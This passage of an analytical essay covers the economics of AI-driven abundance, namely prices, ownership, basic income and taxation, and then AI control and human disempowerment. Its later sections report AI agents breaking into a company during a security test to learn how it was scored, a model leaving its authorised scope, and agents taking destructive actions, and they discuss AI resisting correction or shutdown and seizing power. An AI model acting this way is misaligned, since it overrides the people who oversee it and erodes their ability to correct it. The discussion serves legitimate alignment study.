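Imas and Graelin Mandel asked people to bid for art prints. Telling them that only one copy existed, rather than many, raised their bids by 44 per cent for human-made prints and 21 per cent for AI-made prints. Imas concludes that people regard anything made with AI as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist. The experiment covered only art, and it is less clear that patients would pay extra for a human to read their X-rays.

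Even a mild preference for people could have a large effect on prices if people had all the machine-made goods they wanted. Forethought gives this example of how satisfied someone might be:

u(K, L) = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Suppose machine-made goods can provide up to ten units of satisfaction, and human-made goods only one. The quantity of human-made goods stays at 1 while the quantity of machine-made goods rises from 1 to 10. Consumers spend according to how much they value an extra unit of each good. By the end, an extra machine-made good is worth almost nothing to them, so the share of spending on human-made goods has risen from about 9 per cent to 99 per cent.

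Forethought nevertheless doubts this will happen, because inventors will keep offering new kinds of machine-made goods. In an example Trammell gave Patel, a medieval Mongolian economist might have predicted that rich people would have all the yogurt, yurts and horses they could use and would spend the rest of their money on singers. In fact, rich people found many other things to buy. Human-made goods also take time to enjoy. Somebody who goes to a concert gives up other ways to spend the evening, and gives up more as those improve. Most people wouldn't go back to travelling by horse, even for free, because it is slow and bumpy.

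Imas replies that performers are too narrow an example. He includes teachers, nurses, therapists and hospitality workers, and counts nearly 50 million Americans in such fields. But a nurse's job includes many tasks that patients would happily leave to a machine. An hour of a person's attention could therefore become a luxury or something few people want, and nobody has good enough data to tell which.

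### A household's budget

The effect of all these changes on ordinary people depends on what they buy. As an illustration, take a household that spends $100 a week. Of this, $80 goes on goods that become 99 per cent cheaper, and $20 goes on fixed resources whose price doubles:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Goods that become 99 per cent cheaper | $80.00 | $0.80 |
| Fixed resources whose price doubles | $20.00 | $40.00 |
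| Total | $100.00 | $40.80 |

The same purchases now cost about 41 per cent of what they did, but fixed resources make up 98 per cent of the new cost. Further automation would hardly help, since making the cheap goods free would save the household only another 80 cents a week.

The result depends heavily on the price of fixed resources. If that price rose fivefold instead of doubling, the household would pay $100.80, slightly more than before. A poorer household that spent half its money on rent for land would pay $100.50 even if the price only doubled, so it would be no better off despite other goods being almost free. Both calculations assume that households buy the same things as before. They could instead move somewhere cheaper or live in taller buildings, which would save some money but might leave them further from friends and family.

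### Could essentials become more expensive?

Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, argues that food and other essentials might become much more expensive even as output grows rapidly. He imagines a superintelligent economy in which governments leave markets almost entirely alone and the firms that grow fastest outcompete the rest. The AI systems make their firms grow, as intended.

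The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that in an economy of astronomical size, even a minute share of the output would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that this depends on what the share can buy. Most of the growth might be in online services and other virtual goods, while food would still require land and energy that firms also want. Suppose total output grows a thousandfold, a family's income doubles, and the price of food rises fivefold because firms outbid farmers for fields and electricity. The family can then afford only 40 per cent as much food as before. Pueyo cites the role of biofuels in recent famines as a small example of this competition.

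The argument shows that GDP is a poor measure of whether people have enough. It is less convincing as a prediction, because it holds only if firms' demand for land and energy is unlimited, families' incomes fall far behind, and governments do nothing about it. A ruler who wanted to feed people could reserve some farmland and power for them with little loss to a very productive economy, but the superintelligent firms in Pueyo's scenario would have no reason to do so.

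### Energy, materials and heat

There are good reasons to expect much larger supplies of most resources. Trammell and Korinek note in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025) that natural resources account for less than 5 per cent of income, a share that is not noticeably rising. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. The rare-earth metals in electronics are widespread in the Earth's crust, though usually in low concentrations, so miners could extract far more with enough energy.

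Pueyo largely agrees about minerals. He thinks very advanced technology could turn most resource limits into a single limit on energy, since energy can be used to recover even metals scattered through the environment. With enough energy, even the copper shortage that MacAskill and Moorhouse foresaw would be temporary.

Energy use on Earth has its own limit, because almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. This warming is separate from the greenhouse effect, and Pueyo points out that clean sources such as nuclear fusion and solar power from space would also cause it. He does not calculate the limit, but comparing energy use with sunlight gives a rough estimate. If all the additional energy came from fusion or from space, using ten times as much energy as today would directly warm the Earth by about a tenth of a degree Celsius, a hundred times as much by about one degree, and a thousand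 times as much by about ten. Solar panels on the ground would add much less warming, because they mostly use sunlight that would have heated the Earth anyway.

Waste heat would therefore not prevent everyone from living comfortably, but it could soon stop very fast growth. If energy use grew by 20 per cent a year, it would increase a hundredfold in about 25 years and a thousandfold in about 38. An economy that still ran on fossil fuels would be in trouble much earlier because of its emissions, which Korinek warns could turn the Earth into a "climate hellscape".

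Industry could avoid the heat limit by moving into space. Korinek suggests that high land prices, which have already led people to build skyscrapers, might eventually lead machines to settle beyond the Earth. Moving into space would help most with activities that can be done anywhere, such as computing. It would do little for someone who wants a house by the sea, although moving factories off the planet might free some land.

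### Growth under full automation

In the economic model in *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), growth requires some kinds of work, called bottleneck work, but not others. Restrepo finds that if AGI can do every economically valuable task, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work as computing power expands. Output then grows in line with computing power, even if people still do some of the other work.

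*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) examines what happens if some physical work remains hard to automate. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find easy, such as picking up a cup, can be very hard for machines. If even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, human workers will still be needed even with unlimited computing power. If computing power is limited, a task that is merely very expensive to automate can have the same effect. The paper assumes that such tasks exist, and this need for human workers would end if robots learned to do them all.

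Natural resources could still limit an economy in which machines did everything. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, the long-run growth rate is

g_Y = g_A / (1 − α)

g_A is the rate at which technology improves, and α is the share of income that goes to things the economy can keep accumulating. At present, machines and other capital receive about a third of income, while human labour, which cannot accumulate in the same way, receives most of the rest. With technology improving by 1 per cent a year, output grows by about 1.5 per cent. If machines replace labour and land receives 5 per cent of income, α rises to 95 per cent and growth to 20 per cent a year.

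The result assumes that land's share stays at 5 per cent. If each unit of output needs a minimum amount of land or some other resource, that resource's share rises toward 100 per cent and growth eventually stops. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is unlikely to matter in the foreseeable future, though they base this on today's resource use. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* predicts that land and energy will be the main constraints in the long run.

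Land becomes very expensive even in the optimistic version. If landowners always receive 5 per cent of income and output grows tenfold, they receive ten times as much for the same land. A family whose income also grew tenfold could keep the same land for the same share of its income, but a family whose income stayed the same could afford only a tenth as much land. The household example assumed that the price of fixed resources would only double, which now looks modest.

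### Which kind of post-scarcity is possible

It seems possible to meet everyone's basic needs securely within all these limits. Providing everyone with food, clothing and medical care would take a small part of the output these models predict and use far too little energy to overheat the planet. Eurasia Review reaches a similar conclusion, though it expects people to keep competing for status and money. But people would need either enough income to buy the land and energy they depend on, or protection from being outbid for them.

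The more ambitious kind of post-scarcity, in which most goods cost next to nothing, is plausible for things that machines can make from start to finish. These include clothes, medicines, furniture and probably most food, but only part of the cost of a home would fall this way. A world without trade-offs would still be impossible. Even if robots built flats for almost nothing, a couple who wanted one near their grandchildren would have to outbid other people for the location.

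## Who would own and receive the output

An automated economy could produce plenty for everyone and still leave many people with almost nothing, because most adults get their income by working. If machines did the work more cheaply, people could get an income only from things they owned, payments they had a legal right to, or gifts.

Suppose an economy produces goods worth $100 a year, of which workers receive $65 and the owners of land, buildings and machines receive $35. Automation then raises output to $1,000, at the same prices, and cuts total wages to $5. Average income is ten times higher, but a worker who owns nothing has lost more than nine tenths of her income. She now depends on the owners to share what they receive, or on a government that can make them do so.

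### Why ownership could become more concentrated

Ownership is already much less equal than income. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and Patel, reports that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and that 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. An economy in which nearly all income came from shares could easily exceed that.

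For many poorer families, the main asset is a house, which would give them somewhere to live but no stake in the robots. Even if land became very expensive, most of these families would own little of it. Trammell points out that the price of a typical American house would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

Until now, the need for workers has partly limited how much wealth owners can accumulate. If haulage firms buy more lorries than there are drivers, the extra lorries earn little and drivers can demand higher wages. Driverless lorries would remove that limit, so owners could keep adding machines without sharing more of the income with workers.

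Rich people also tend to save more and earn higher returns, partly because they can invest in private companies that ordinary savers cannot buy into. Suppose one family has 100 times as much wealth as another, and its fortune grows by 40 per cent a year while the other's grows by 30 per cent. After 30 years the richer family has about 920 times as much. Both families are far richer than before, but the poorer one has much less chance of outbidding the other for land or political influence.

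The same problem exists between countries. Poor countries have caught up with rich ones mainly by combining their cheap labour with imported machines and methods. If labour stops being useful, they can no longer catch up this way, and natural resources earn too little to be an easy substitute.

### Laine's case that capital will matter more

The writer Rudolf Laine argues that money will buy results more easily than ever after AGI, contrary to the common idea that it will stop mattering. At present a rich person can't reliably buy great work, because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and often committed to their own projects. The Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's well-funded attempt to build an aeroplane. If the best engineer were a program, anyone who could pay for the chips could run a thousand copies of it. Investors might not need human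 founders, since AI could start and run hundreds of companies for them. People without money would then lose the main way of acquiring it, which is selling their labour.

Like Kulveit and colleagues, Laine expects governments to have less reason to look after people once machines do the work. Feudal lords treated peasants far worse than modern states treat their citizens, but still needed them alive. A ruler with automated farms and armies would have little need for people, and spending on them would leave less money for AI that could help the country compete. Laine regards democracy as the best protection against this, but notes that only about 13 per cent of the world's population lives in a liberal democracy.

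Existing advantages would therefore become more entrenched. Laine doubts that governments would choose to reduce them, because past reductions in inequality came mostly from total war, revolution, state collapse and pandemics. In his best case, the world resembles a richer, more unequal Norway, with AI instead of oil as the source of wealth. Everyone lives well, but people's positions depend on what their families owned before AGI. In worse cases, a few trillionaires hold almost unlimited power, or humanity slowly dies out.

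Some writers call a society like this techno-feudalism. *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (Stiefenhofer, 2025) tries to measure the change with a "power shift" index, the share of all income that goes to AGI labour and capital. If AGI earns $800 of every $1,000, the index is 0.8. The index would be the same whether one person owned all the AGI or every citizen owned an equal share, so it measures how much ownership matters but not how widely it is spread. The paper's remedies, including a universal dividend from AI, would change who receives the $800 without necessarily changing the index.

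### How much charity would be enough?

Laine does not think inequality would necessarily leave people poor. Even if only the United States became rich from AI and its government gave foreigners nothing, he suggests, private gifts might end material poverty. Giving $500,000 to each of 8 billion people would cost $4,000 trillion. His figures imply that American billionaires owned about $5.7 trillion, so giving away 1 per cent would provide $57 billion. Their wealth would have to grow about 70,000-fold, or double roughly 16 times, before 1 per cent was enough.

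A higher starting figure hardly changes the result. American billionaires now own roughly $8 trillion. One per cent of that is $80 billion, and their wealth would have to grow 50,000-fold, which takes 15.6 doublings. The speed of growth matters much more. If their wealth doubled every six months, it would grow enough in about eight years, but at 3 per cent a year it would take about 370.

The size of the gift also matters little, as long as it is not zero. If billionaires gave 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, their wealth would need to double fewer than seven more times for them to give the same amount. But the calculation assumes that they would give to foreigners who could offer them nothing in return. Their wealth would also have to buy 50,000 times as much of what people need. A fortune that grew mainly because computing companies became more valuable might buy much less food and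 land than its size suggested.

### Alexander's reply

In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives several reasons to doubt Laine's prediction. One is that superintelligences might be so well aligned that they would even out wealth themselves, perhaps over a generation or two so that the rich did not feel robbed. He is not optimistic about this, because companies would have to let AI follow its own moral judgement instead of their instructions. Companies and governments always have an interest in telling AI to obey them. Even a selfless company might refuse, because it could never be certain that the AI was aligned and might need to switch it off. Yudkowsky's equal shares of the Solar System would need a developer willing to take that risk.

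Alexander thinks it quite likely that democratic governments would tax large fortunes. Voters may tolerate such fortunes while the economy needs entrepreneurs, but they might be less patient with immortal plutocrats who do no work. If the economy grew by 20 per cent a year and the largest fortunes earned 25 per cent, those fortunes would become an ever larger share of the economy. A 40 per cent tax on their returns would cut their growth to 15 per cent, and their share would halve about every 16 years.

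This explains why voters would want the tax, but Laine worries that rulers might no longer have to listen to them. Alexander answers that power might be divided among several AI companies, or that the government might control enough AI of its own, so nobody could overthrow it. He suggests that the White House ask companies now to make their systems obey the government rather than the company if the two conflict. That would help against a coup by a company, but not against a government that stopped holding elections.

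In a later Astral Codex Ten post, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander calls rule by a few owners a narrow possibility between extinction and abundance for all. Even then, he writes, people would be fine, because some of the owners would give money away. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged 10 per cent of his wealth, so at worst a person might own a moon in one of his galaxies. *On Owning Galaxies* calls it a failure of imagination to suppose that property rights would survive a singularity and let people trade AI shares for galaxies. If those rights did not survive, owners such as Amodei might have no such wealth to give away.

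### Millidge's case that owners would lose too

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that owning capital would not keep humans in charge of a competitive AI economy, even if nobody broke the law or seized anything. His main comparison is with the landed aristocracy, who held most of the capital and controlled politics before the industrial revolution, and so seemed well placed to profit from it. Within 100 to 200 years they had become minor figures, because most of the new wealth came from factories, railways and other things they did not own.

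Buying a little of everything would have been hard then, and would be hard now. Much of the growth in a changing economy comes from new companies that outsiders cannot invest in, or that need little outside money. The people who run companies also know more about them than shareholders do, and can keep some of the gains. Millidge expects that if independent AI agents founded and managed the companies, they would receive some of the gains, which they could reinvest.

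If human owners began with all the wealth and kept 99 per cent of their share in each round of growth, they would own half after 69 rounds. If they kept only half their share each time, which Millidge thinks is closer to what established owners manage, they would own less than 0.1 per cent after ten. If the economy grew tenfold in each round, they would still become five times as rich each time their share halved. Millidge accepts that people could live very well for decades or longer, but expects them to lose power, which would be dangerous if they and the AI systems later needed the same energy.

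An important weakness of the comparison is that the industrialists who displaced aristocrats had a legal right to own factories, whereas AI systems have no such right unless someone grants it. Millidge proposes preventing the emergence of AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves financially. That would stop the open transfer of wealth to AI, but a shareholder who doesn't understand what her company's AI is doing may still own the company in name only.

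Laine and Millidge both think most people would lose economic power. Laine expects today's owners to keep their advantages permanently, while Millidge expects new kinds of capital to make those advantages irrelevant. Alexander is more hopeful because he expects elected governments to remain strong enough to tax whoever becomes rich. All three accept that people could still live comfortably. Laine's scenario is the most plausible if the state does little besides protect existing property, Alexander's if voters still control the state, and Millidge's if AI systems can build up wealth or control of their own.

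### A guaranteed income

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. In a country that produces $100,000 per person, paying everyone $20,000 would take a fifth of output. If output rose tenfold, the same payment would take 2 per cent. It would be easier to afford, but people living on it would be far behind owners bidding for the same land. Setting the payment at a fixed share of output would avoid this.

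Anthropic (2026) proposes different help at different levels of unemployment. For the United States, it recommends longer unemployment insurance at about 10 per cent unemployment, with monthly payments for people who have used up their insurance. It would also support rules that slow the replacement of workers, provided they apply to every firm. For unprecedented unemployment, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* mentions a basic income, publicly owned investment funds and ways of sharing company equity, though the company says it is less certain about the right answers at that level. Amodei has suggested paying for a basic income by taxing AI companies or raising the tax on capital gains, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income*.

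Fortune (2026) reported that the American unemployment rate was 4.3 per cent when the framework came out. If a country waited for mass unemployment before creating a permanent income, workers would have to negotiate it when they had little bargaining power from withholding their labour. In a democracy, people who depended on the payment could still vote to keep it. Writing it into a constitution would make it harder to repeal, but courts need officials and police to enforce their rulings, and by then those officials and police might be machines that obey the government.

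### A share of the capital

A public wealth fund would own shares in companies and pay their dividends to citizens. If companies made a profit of $50,000 a year for every citizen and paid out half, a fund with a fifth of the shares could give each person $5,000 a year. The payment would rise with profits.

OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) offers what the company calls early and exploratory ideas for sharing prosperity. According to The Decoder, they include a fund that would pass the proceeds of AI growth directly to citizens. To set it up, a government would have to raise taxes to buy shares in AI companies or persuade the companies to give them up. Fortune (2026) reported that critics saw the ideas as cover for "regulatory nihilism". OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) later announced grants to 14 independent projects on economic opportunity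 and resilience. The grants pay for further work on such ideas and do not give the public any shares.

Personal accounts would give people capital of their own. The American government has begun to open investment accounts for children at birth, with an initial deposit of $1,000. Anthropic wants the government to make the accounts permanent, extend them to all working-age adults, and fund them partly from equity in AI companies. At a return of 7 per cent a year, $1,000 becomes about $3,400 by a child's eighteenth birthday. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would grow too slowly to make up for a permanent loss of work if it came soon.

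People could also spend or lose what was in their accounts, and without wages they could not replace it. Trammell suggests that governments might have to limit how quickly people spend their capital. A public fund would avoid this problem but leave the shares under the control of whoever runs the government.

Shares may be safer than benefits because a government that confiscated them would alarm every other shareholder, including rich and influential ones. But small shareholders can lose out without any confiscation. If a fund held 10 per cent of a company, and the company doubled the number of its shares and sold the new ones cheaply to insiders, the fund would own 5 per cent of a company that had gained little from the sale. Courts can stop this today, but citizens would need them to still be able to do so when the state relied on the company for its defence.

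### Taxes on capital and computing

Governments would need taxes to fund most of these payments. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's proposals include higher capital gains taxes for top earners and corporate taxes on earnings from AI. Trammell argues that, once machines do all the work, a steep tax on large holdings of capital would be almost the only way to stop inequality from growing. Governments would no longer have to worry about discouraging hard work, but the tax would slow growth because owners would invest less.

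Owners could also move their capital abroad. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. She leaves her existing machines where they are but puts all her profits into the other country. If her capital earns 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country will have twice as much of it as the high-tax country after about eight years, or after about seven months if the return is 100 per cent. Robot factories would make moving easier, since they could operate in places with no skilled workers.

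Land can't be moved to avoid a tax, but a tax on natural resources can't raise more than they earn, which is now about 5 per cent of income. Trammell also recommends heavy taxes on large inheritances, because people seem to save less for their heirs than for themselves, so the tax would discourage less saving.

Countries could agree on a common tax to stop capital from moving to tax havens. They can now punish a haven by refusing to trade with it, but one full of robot factories might soon outgrow them. They would therefore need to agree before growth became very fast.

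A tax on computing might be harder to escape. *Token Taxes* proposes a surcharge on the use of AI models, collected where customers buy the service. A hospital in Kenya that used a model running in Texas would pay the tax in Kenya, so countries without data centres could raise money too. Auditors would first check usage from outside the system, then apply standard tax rates, and finally inspect the systems themselves. Anthropic also included taxes on computing in a 2025 list of ideas that it did not endorse, according to Eastgate Software's *Anthropic Outlines Policies to Manage AI's Economic Impact*.

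A sales tax works best when AI companies sell to many customers. A company that used its own AI to run its own mines and factories would make no sale to tax, and auditors would have to inspect it from the inside to find out how much computing it used. A government could send them only if it were still stronger than the company.

Trammell hopes that ordinary people could keep some power even if nobody needed their work, because they could still cause destruction. But a right to be paid that rested on threats would be dangerous for everyone, and people could lose it to better surveillance or an automated army.

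### Agreements made in advance

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes that possible winners agree to share before anyone knows who will win. The United States and China, for instance, could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reached superintelligence first. Suppose the winner would control an economy 1,000 times the size of the loser's present one. A country with a one-in-five chance of winning could take that gamble or accept a guaranteed fifth of that economy. Both options average 200 times its present output, but the gamble leaves it with nothing four times out of five. It should much prefer the guarantee, since that much output would meet almost any need.

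Once one country has won, it no longer has a selfish reason to keep the promise. OpenAI's early structure shows how this can happen on a smaller scale. The company capped its investors' profits at 100 times their investment, and anything beyond that would go to a non-profit. The promise was easy to make while such profits seemed remote. In late 2024 the company announced plans for a more conventional structure, and Astral Codex Ten quotes an investor as saying there was a lot of talk of removing the cap.

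Countries could make such a promise harder to break by carrying out part of it early. They might exchange shares in their AI companies, place some of their chips on each other's territory, or let foreign inspectors confirm that their AI systems are instructed to honour the agreement. A winner powerful enough to ignore its rivals could still take back the shares and chips. The instructions would then be the only obstacle, and only if the winner could not rewrite them.

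## Whether humans could direct or correct the system

An instruction to share the output helps people only if the AI follows it and nobody can secretly rewrite it. The post-scarcity scenario rests on at least five assumptions about these conditions, and any one could fail while the others hold. Writers often treat them as a single problem, called control or alignment.

### Five assumptions

1. Developers give the AI the goals they intend.
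2. The AI keeps those goals as it changes itself.
3. People can tell whether it has kept them.
4. People can correct it after it has taken control of civilisation.
5. The people who can correct it use that power for everyone else.

Suppose developers want an AI to run the world's hospitals and keep people healthy. They might define health wrongly, measuring it by how rarely people see a doctor, so the AI makes appointments hard to get. Or they might define it correctly, but after many redesigns the AI counts only years of life and forbids people to climb mountains. Its reports may look the same as before, so nobody notices the change. Or people may notice, but by then the AI also controls the power stations and the police, and ignores their complaints. Even if it still accepts new orders, the officials who give them may care mainly about treatment for their own families.

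The importance of each assumption depends on whether the AI obeys people or acts on its own benevolent judgement, as Yudkowsky's Sysop would:

| Assumption | If the AI obeys people | If the AI uses its own judgement |
|---|---|---|
| It has the intended goals | Needed, though the main goal is to do what its directors ask | Needed, and the goals must cover cases nobody foresaw |
| It keeps them | Needed | Needed |
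| People can tell | Needed, because directors cannot stop disobedience they don't notice | Needed before anyone gives it power, less useful afterwards |
| People can correct it after capture | Needed, because its directors will make mistakes | Not needed if the first two assumptions hold completely |
| Those people act for others | Needed | Needed when developers choose its goals |

The fourth assumption is fairly easy to satisfy with an obedient AI, since it will accept new orders, but everyone else depends on the people who give them. An AI that takes no orders removes that danger, but any mistake in its goals could be permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought which holds that people can never regain control of a superintelligence once somebody switches it on with the wrong goals.

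Yudkowsky (2001) wrote in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* that "you cannot coerce a self-modifying AI." A system that can rewrite every part of itself can delete any restriction it sees no reason to keep. He therefore wanted an AI that agreed with its restrictions and would help its programmers improve them. If he was right, people could correct an AI after capture only if it still wanted them to, so the fourth assumption depends heavily on the first two.

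For the period before capture, Yudkowsky suggested counting the improvements the AI had made to itself that no programmer had looked at. At 50,000, the AI would call the programmers and stop pursuing growth for its own sake. At 51,000, it would halt and wait for them. At one improvement a second, the call would come after about 14 hours and the halt about 17 minutes later. At a thousand a second, the call would come after 50 seconds and the halt one second later.

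The halt makes up for slow programmers only if the AI complies with it. Yudkowsky conceded that an AI that understood why it should slow down could probably be trusted to improve at any speed. The AIs that lack this understanding most need the halt, but they may also be the least likely to comply with it.

### Does power corrupt minds that did not evolve?

Yudkowsky was willing to let a friendly AI gain power quickly because he thought fear of powerful minds in general was "unfounded". He argued that humans abuse power because evolution favoured ancestors who did, and that an AI, having no such ancestors, would have no hidden urge to do so if it gained power.

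Yudkowsky's longest example is retaliation. People hit back by instinct, partly because their brains are too slow to work out the consequences in the middle of a fight. A much faster machine could work out each time whether hitting back served its goals, and would gain almost nothing by adopting a permanent desire for revenge. By the same reasoning, an AI could use power for some purpose without coming to want power for itself. Yudkowsky thought evolution had added selfishness to minds, so an AI's designers would not have to suppress it.

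This is a good reason not to picture a superintelligence as a human dictator. But the argument fits the hand-programmed AI he had in mind better than it fits present systems. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who lie, flatter and seize power, so they could pick up some of those habits without having evolved.

A ruler can also use power badly without being selfish. Even a kind king will repeat his mistakes if nobody dares to contradict him, and a machine that nobody can correct might do the same. If the AI obeys people, the evolutionary argument is no reassurance, because the minds in charge are human.

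Another argument for fearing powerful AI is that gaining resources, staying switched on and keeping the same goal all help with almost any goal. An AI that wanted only to cure diseases would cure none if somebody switched it off, and if somebody changed its goal to making furniture, it would later neglect the patients it cares about now. Steve Omohundro made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014).

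Yudkowsky had accepted much of it in 2001. He expected a wide range of goals to give an AI reasons to turn all the matter in the Solar System into computers or machinery, even for an extremely small gain, unless its goals gave some value to what was already there. He called this the main reason to make sure the first superintelligence was friendly. His claim about corruption therefore meant only that a friendly AI would not turn into a tyrant, and did not cover what an indifferent one would do.

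He also proposed a way to stop an AI from defending its goals. The AI would treat its present goals as a possibly mistaken description of what it ought to want, much as a scientist treats a theory. It would then have a reason to welcome correction, which might bring it closer to the right answer. But developers would have to get this attitude right the first time, before the AI could resist their attempts to fix it.

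The argument about resources also has limits. Like AI Impacts, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a capable AI need not seek power, since this depends on the system and the restrictions on it. Yudkowsky gave the exception of an AI whose goal is to end its own existence. An AI with a task it can finish once and for all also has no reason to continue afterwards.

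Competition might favour greedy AI systems. In an online discussion of *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, one commenter asks why intelligence should be greedy when so many human traditions recommend moderation. Another replies that greedy systems would outnumber moderate ones. A third objects that ruthlessness does not always win, since the head of a trillion-dollar company is usually less ruthless than a mid-level drug dealer. But companies operate under laws that punish some kinds of ruthlessness, which suggests that AI systems would need something similar.

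Yudkowsky became far more pessimistic. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, because its makers could not reliably give it the goals they wanted. He could believe this without changing his mind about corruption, because an AI that never cared about people need not be corrupted to harm them.

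### What AI systems did in 2026

Some AI systems already go beyond what people have authorised. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. METR's investigation the following month found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. If so, an ordinary goal gave them a reason to seek access nobody had granted, as Omohundro's argument would predict.

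OpenAI shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which agents took destructive actions, disclosed sensitive information and partly took over a computer system.

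OpenAI has also reported reduced monitorability, meaning that it has become harder to tell what a model is doing and why. This bears on the third assumption, because a company that cannot follow a model's reasoning has to judge the model by its behaviour, and a model might behave well in a test for the wrong reasons.

Anthropic's work on automated alignment research gives more reason for hope. If AI systems can help with safety research, it might keep up with an intelligence explosion, which human researchers alone probably could not do. But people still have to judge the results, which is manageable when an experiment gives a clear score and much harder when they must decide whether a system more intelligent than they are has good intentions.

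The incidents show that developers cannot yet count on the first assumption, even in systems they know well. They are less discouraging about the third and fourth, since people discovered what the agents had done and OpenAI held back a model. However, nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed, and OpenAI still owned the computers. A superintelligence that ran its own factories and power stations would probably be much harder to hold back.

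A more capable system might also understand its instructions better and make fewer of these mistakes, or it might hide them better. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that research on existing systems can show that a kind of failure happens, but cannot by itself give the probability of extinction or permanent loss of control. The 2026 evidence is strong enough to rule out complacency about alignment, but we can infer little from it about how often the failures would persist in a superintelligence.

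### Control over a life, an organisation and a civilisation

Chin and colleagues define control as people's ability to set plausibly attainable goals and achieve them reliably. Most discussions of losing control focus instead on whether people can restrain an AI.

An AI with no ambition to rule could still cause people to lose control of something, even if no one else gained control of it. To control flooding, for example, a town has to be able to choose the goal of staying dry and revise it as the river changes. It has to keep observing the water, deciding what to do and acting. Its pumps must be powerful enough for the floods it faces, and its departments must not work against each other. If any of these fails, the town can lose control of flooding.

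The definition of control leaves out goals that people would achieve whatever they did, so nobody controls the sunrise, for example. If machines fed everyone regardless of what anyone wanted or decided, people would therefore have no control over being fed, even though they had plenty of food.

A person can begin to lose control by relying on an AI's help. Chin and colleagues describe three randomised trials in which people worked on problems with an AI assistant and then lost access to it without warning. In the fractions task, they then solved 57 per cent of the problems, compared with 73 per cent for people who had never had the assistant.

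Losing a skill to an AI assistant would not matter much if the assistant were always available. Few people can light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but matches have made people better at lighting fires. The loss is more serious when the skill is judgement. Suppose an AI chooses a woman's doctor, job, home and friends, and she becomes healthier, richer and less lonely as a result. If she can still tell it that she wants a different life, she has delegated a great deal but kept control of what matters most to her. If she no longer knows how to form such a wish, or the AI would talk her out of it, she has lost that control, even though her life has improved by every material measure.

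Organisations can make the same trade without noticing. The payments company Klarna reported that its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine requests in under two minutes, compared with eleven for people. The company slowed its hiring, but service got worse, especially in unusual cases, and it began recruiting people again. Klarna regained control because there were still people who knew how to do the work. Sahoo warns that a public body that had lost its skilled staff might have shorter queues and lower costs but could not regain control in this way.

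Keeping a person in the process does not solve this if the person has stopped paying attention. Chin and colleagues describe a Starbucks promotion in South Korea that used an AI-generated slogan, which many people took as mocking the country's pro-democracy movement. The four-stage approval process involved seven people, some of whom signed without opening the attachments.

Humanity has no central government, but it can sometimes set a goal and reach it. For example, after scientists found that certain chemicals were thinning the ozone layer, governments agreed to ban them, and the layer began to recover. Chin and colleagues think humanity's resilience comes largely from having many peoples and institutions that fail for unrelated reasons. If most of them relied on a few similar AI systems, they would make similar mistakes. By late 2025, three companies held an estimated 88 per cent of the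 market for language models that businesses connect to their software.

AI could also influence what humanity wants. In a 2023 experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, turning on the algorithmic feed shifted people's political attitudes, and the shift lasted after they turned it off. A future AI that selected most of the world's news and conversation might end hunger and disease while gradually determining what people regarded as a good life, so they could get everything they wanted but have had little say in what that was.

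People don't have to supervise every decision to control the system. A shepherd controls a flock through a dog without giving an order to each sheep, but can still call the dog back or take up another trade. In a post-scarcity world, the corresponding test is whether people could still change the aims of the economy that provides for them, and whether the change would have any effect.

### Permanent disempowerment with survival

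Sienicki and Sienicki define permanent disempowerment as humanity's loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction, along with any realistic way to regain it. They distinguish it from extinction and the collapse of civilisation, and note that it is compatible with material prosperity. People who delegate decisions to the system are not necessarily disempowered in this sense, because they may keep the right and the ability to take those decisions back.

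Vladimir Nesov argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* that humanity will probably be permanently disempowered if AI development continues on its present course and soon produces AGI. He starts from the premise that superintelligent machines would have no use for people. Farm animals suffer because farmers get something out of them, and conquered peoples suffered partly for the same reason. An AI with nothing to gain from humans would have no comparable reason to treat them badly.

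Treating humans well would also take few resources. Once technology is mature, the only serious drawback of keeping humanity is the matter and energy it uses, and a tiny share would be enough for a very good life. Nesov therefore thinks humanity's survival requires only a little goodwill from AI systems, which they might get from learning on human writing or from partly successful attempts at alignment. He compares the situation to discovering a civilisation of intelligent octopuses, which most people would not want to die out if they could save it safely using almost no resources.

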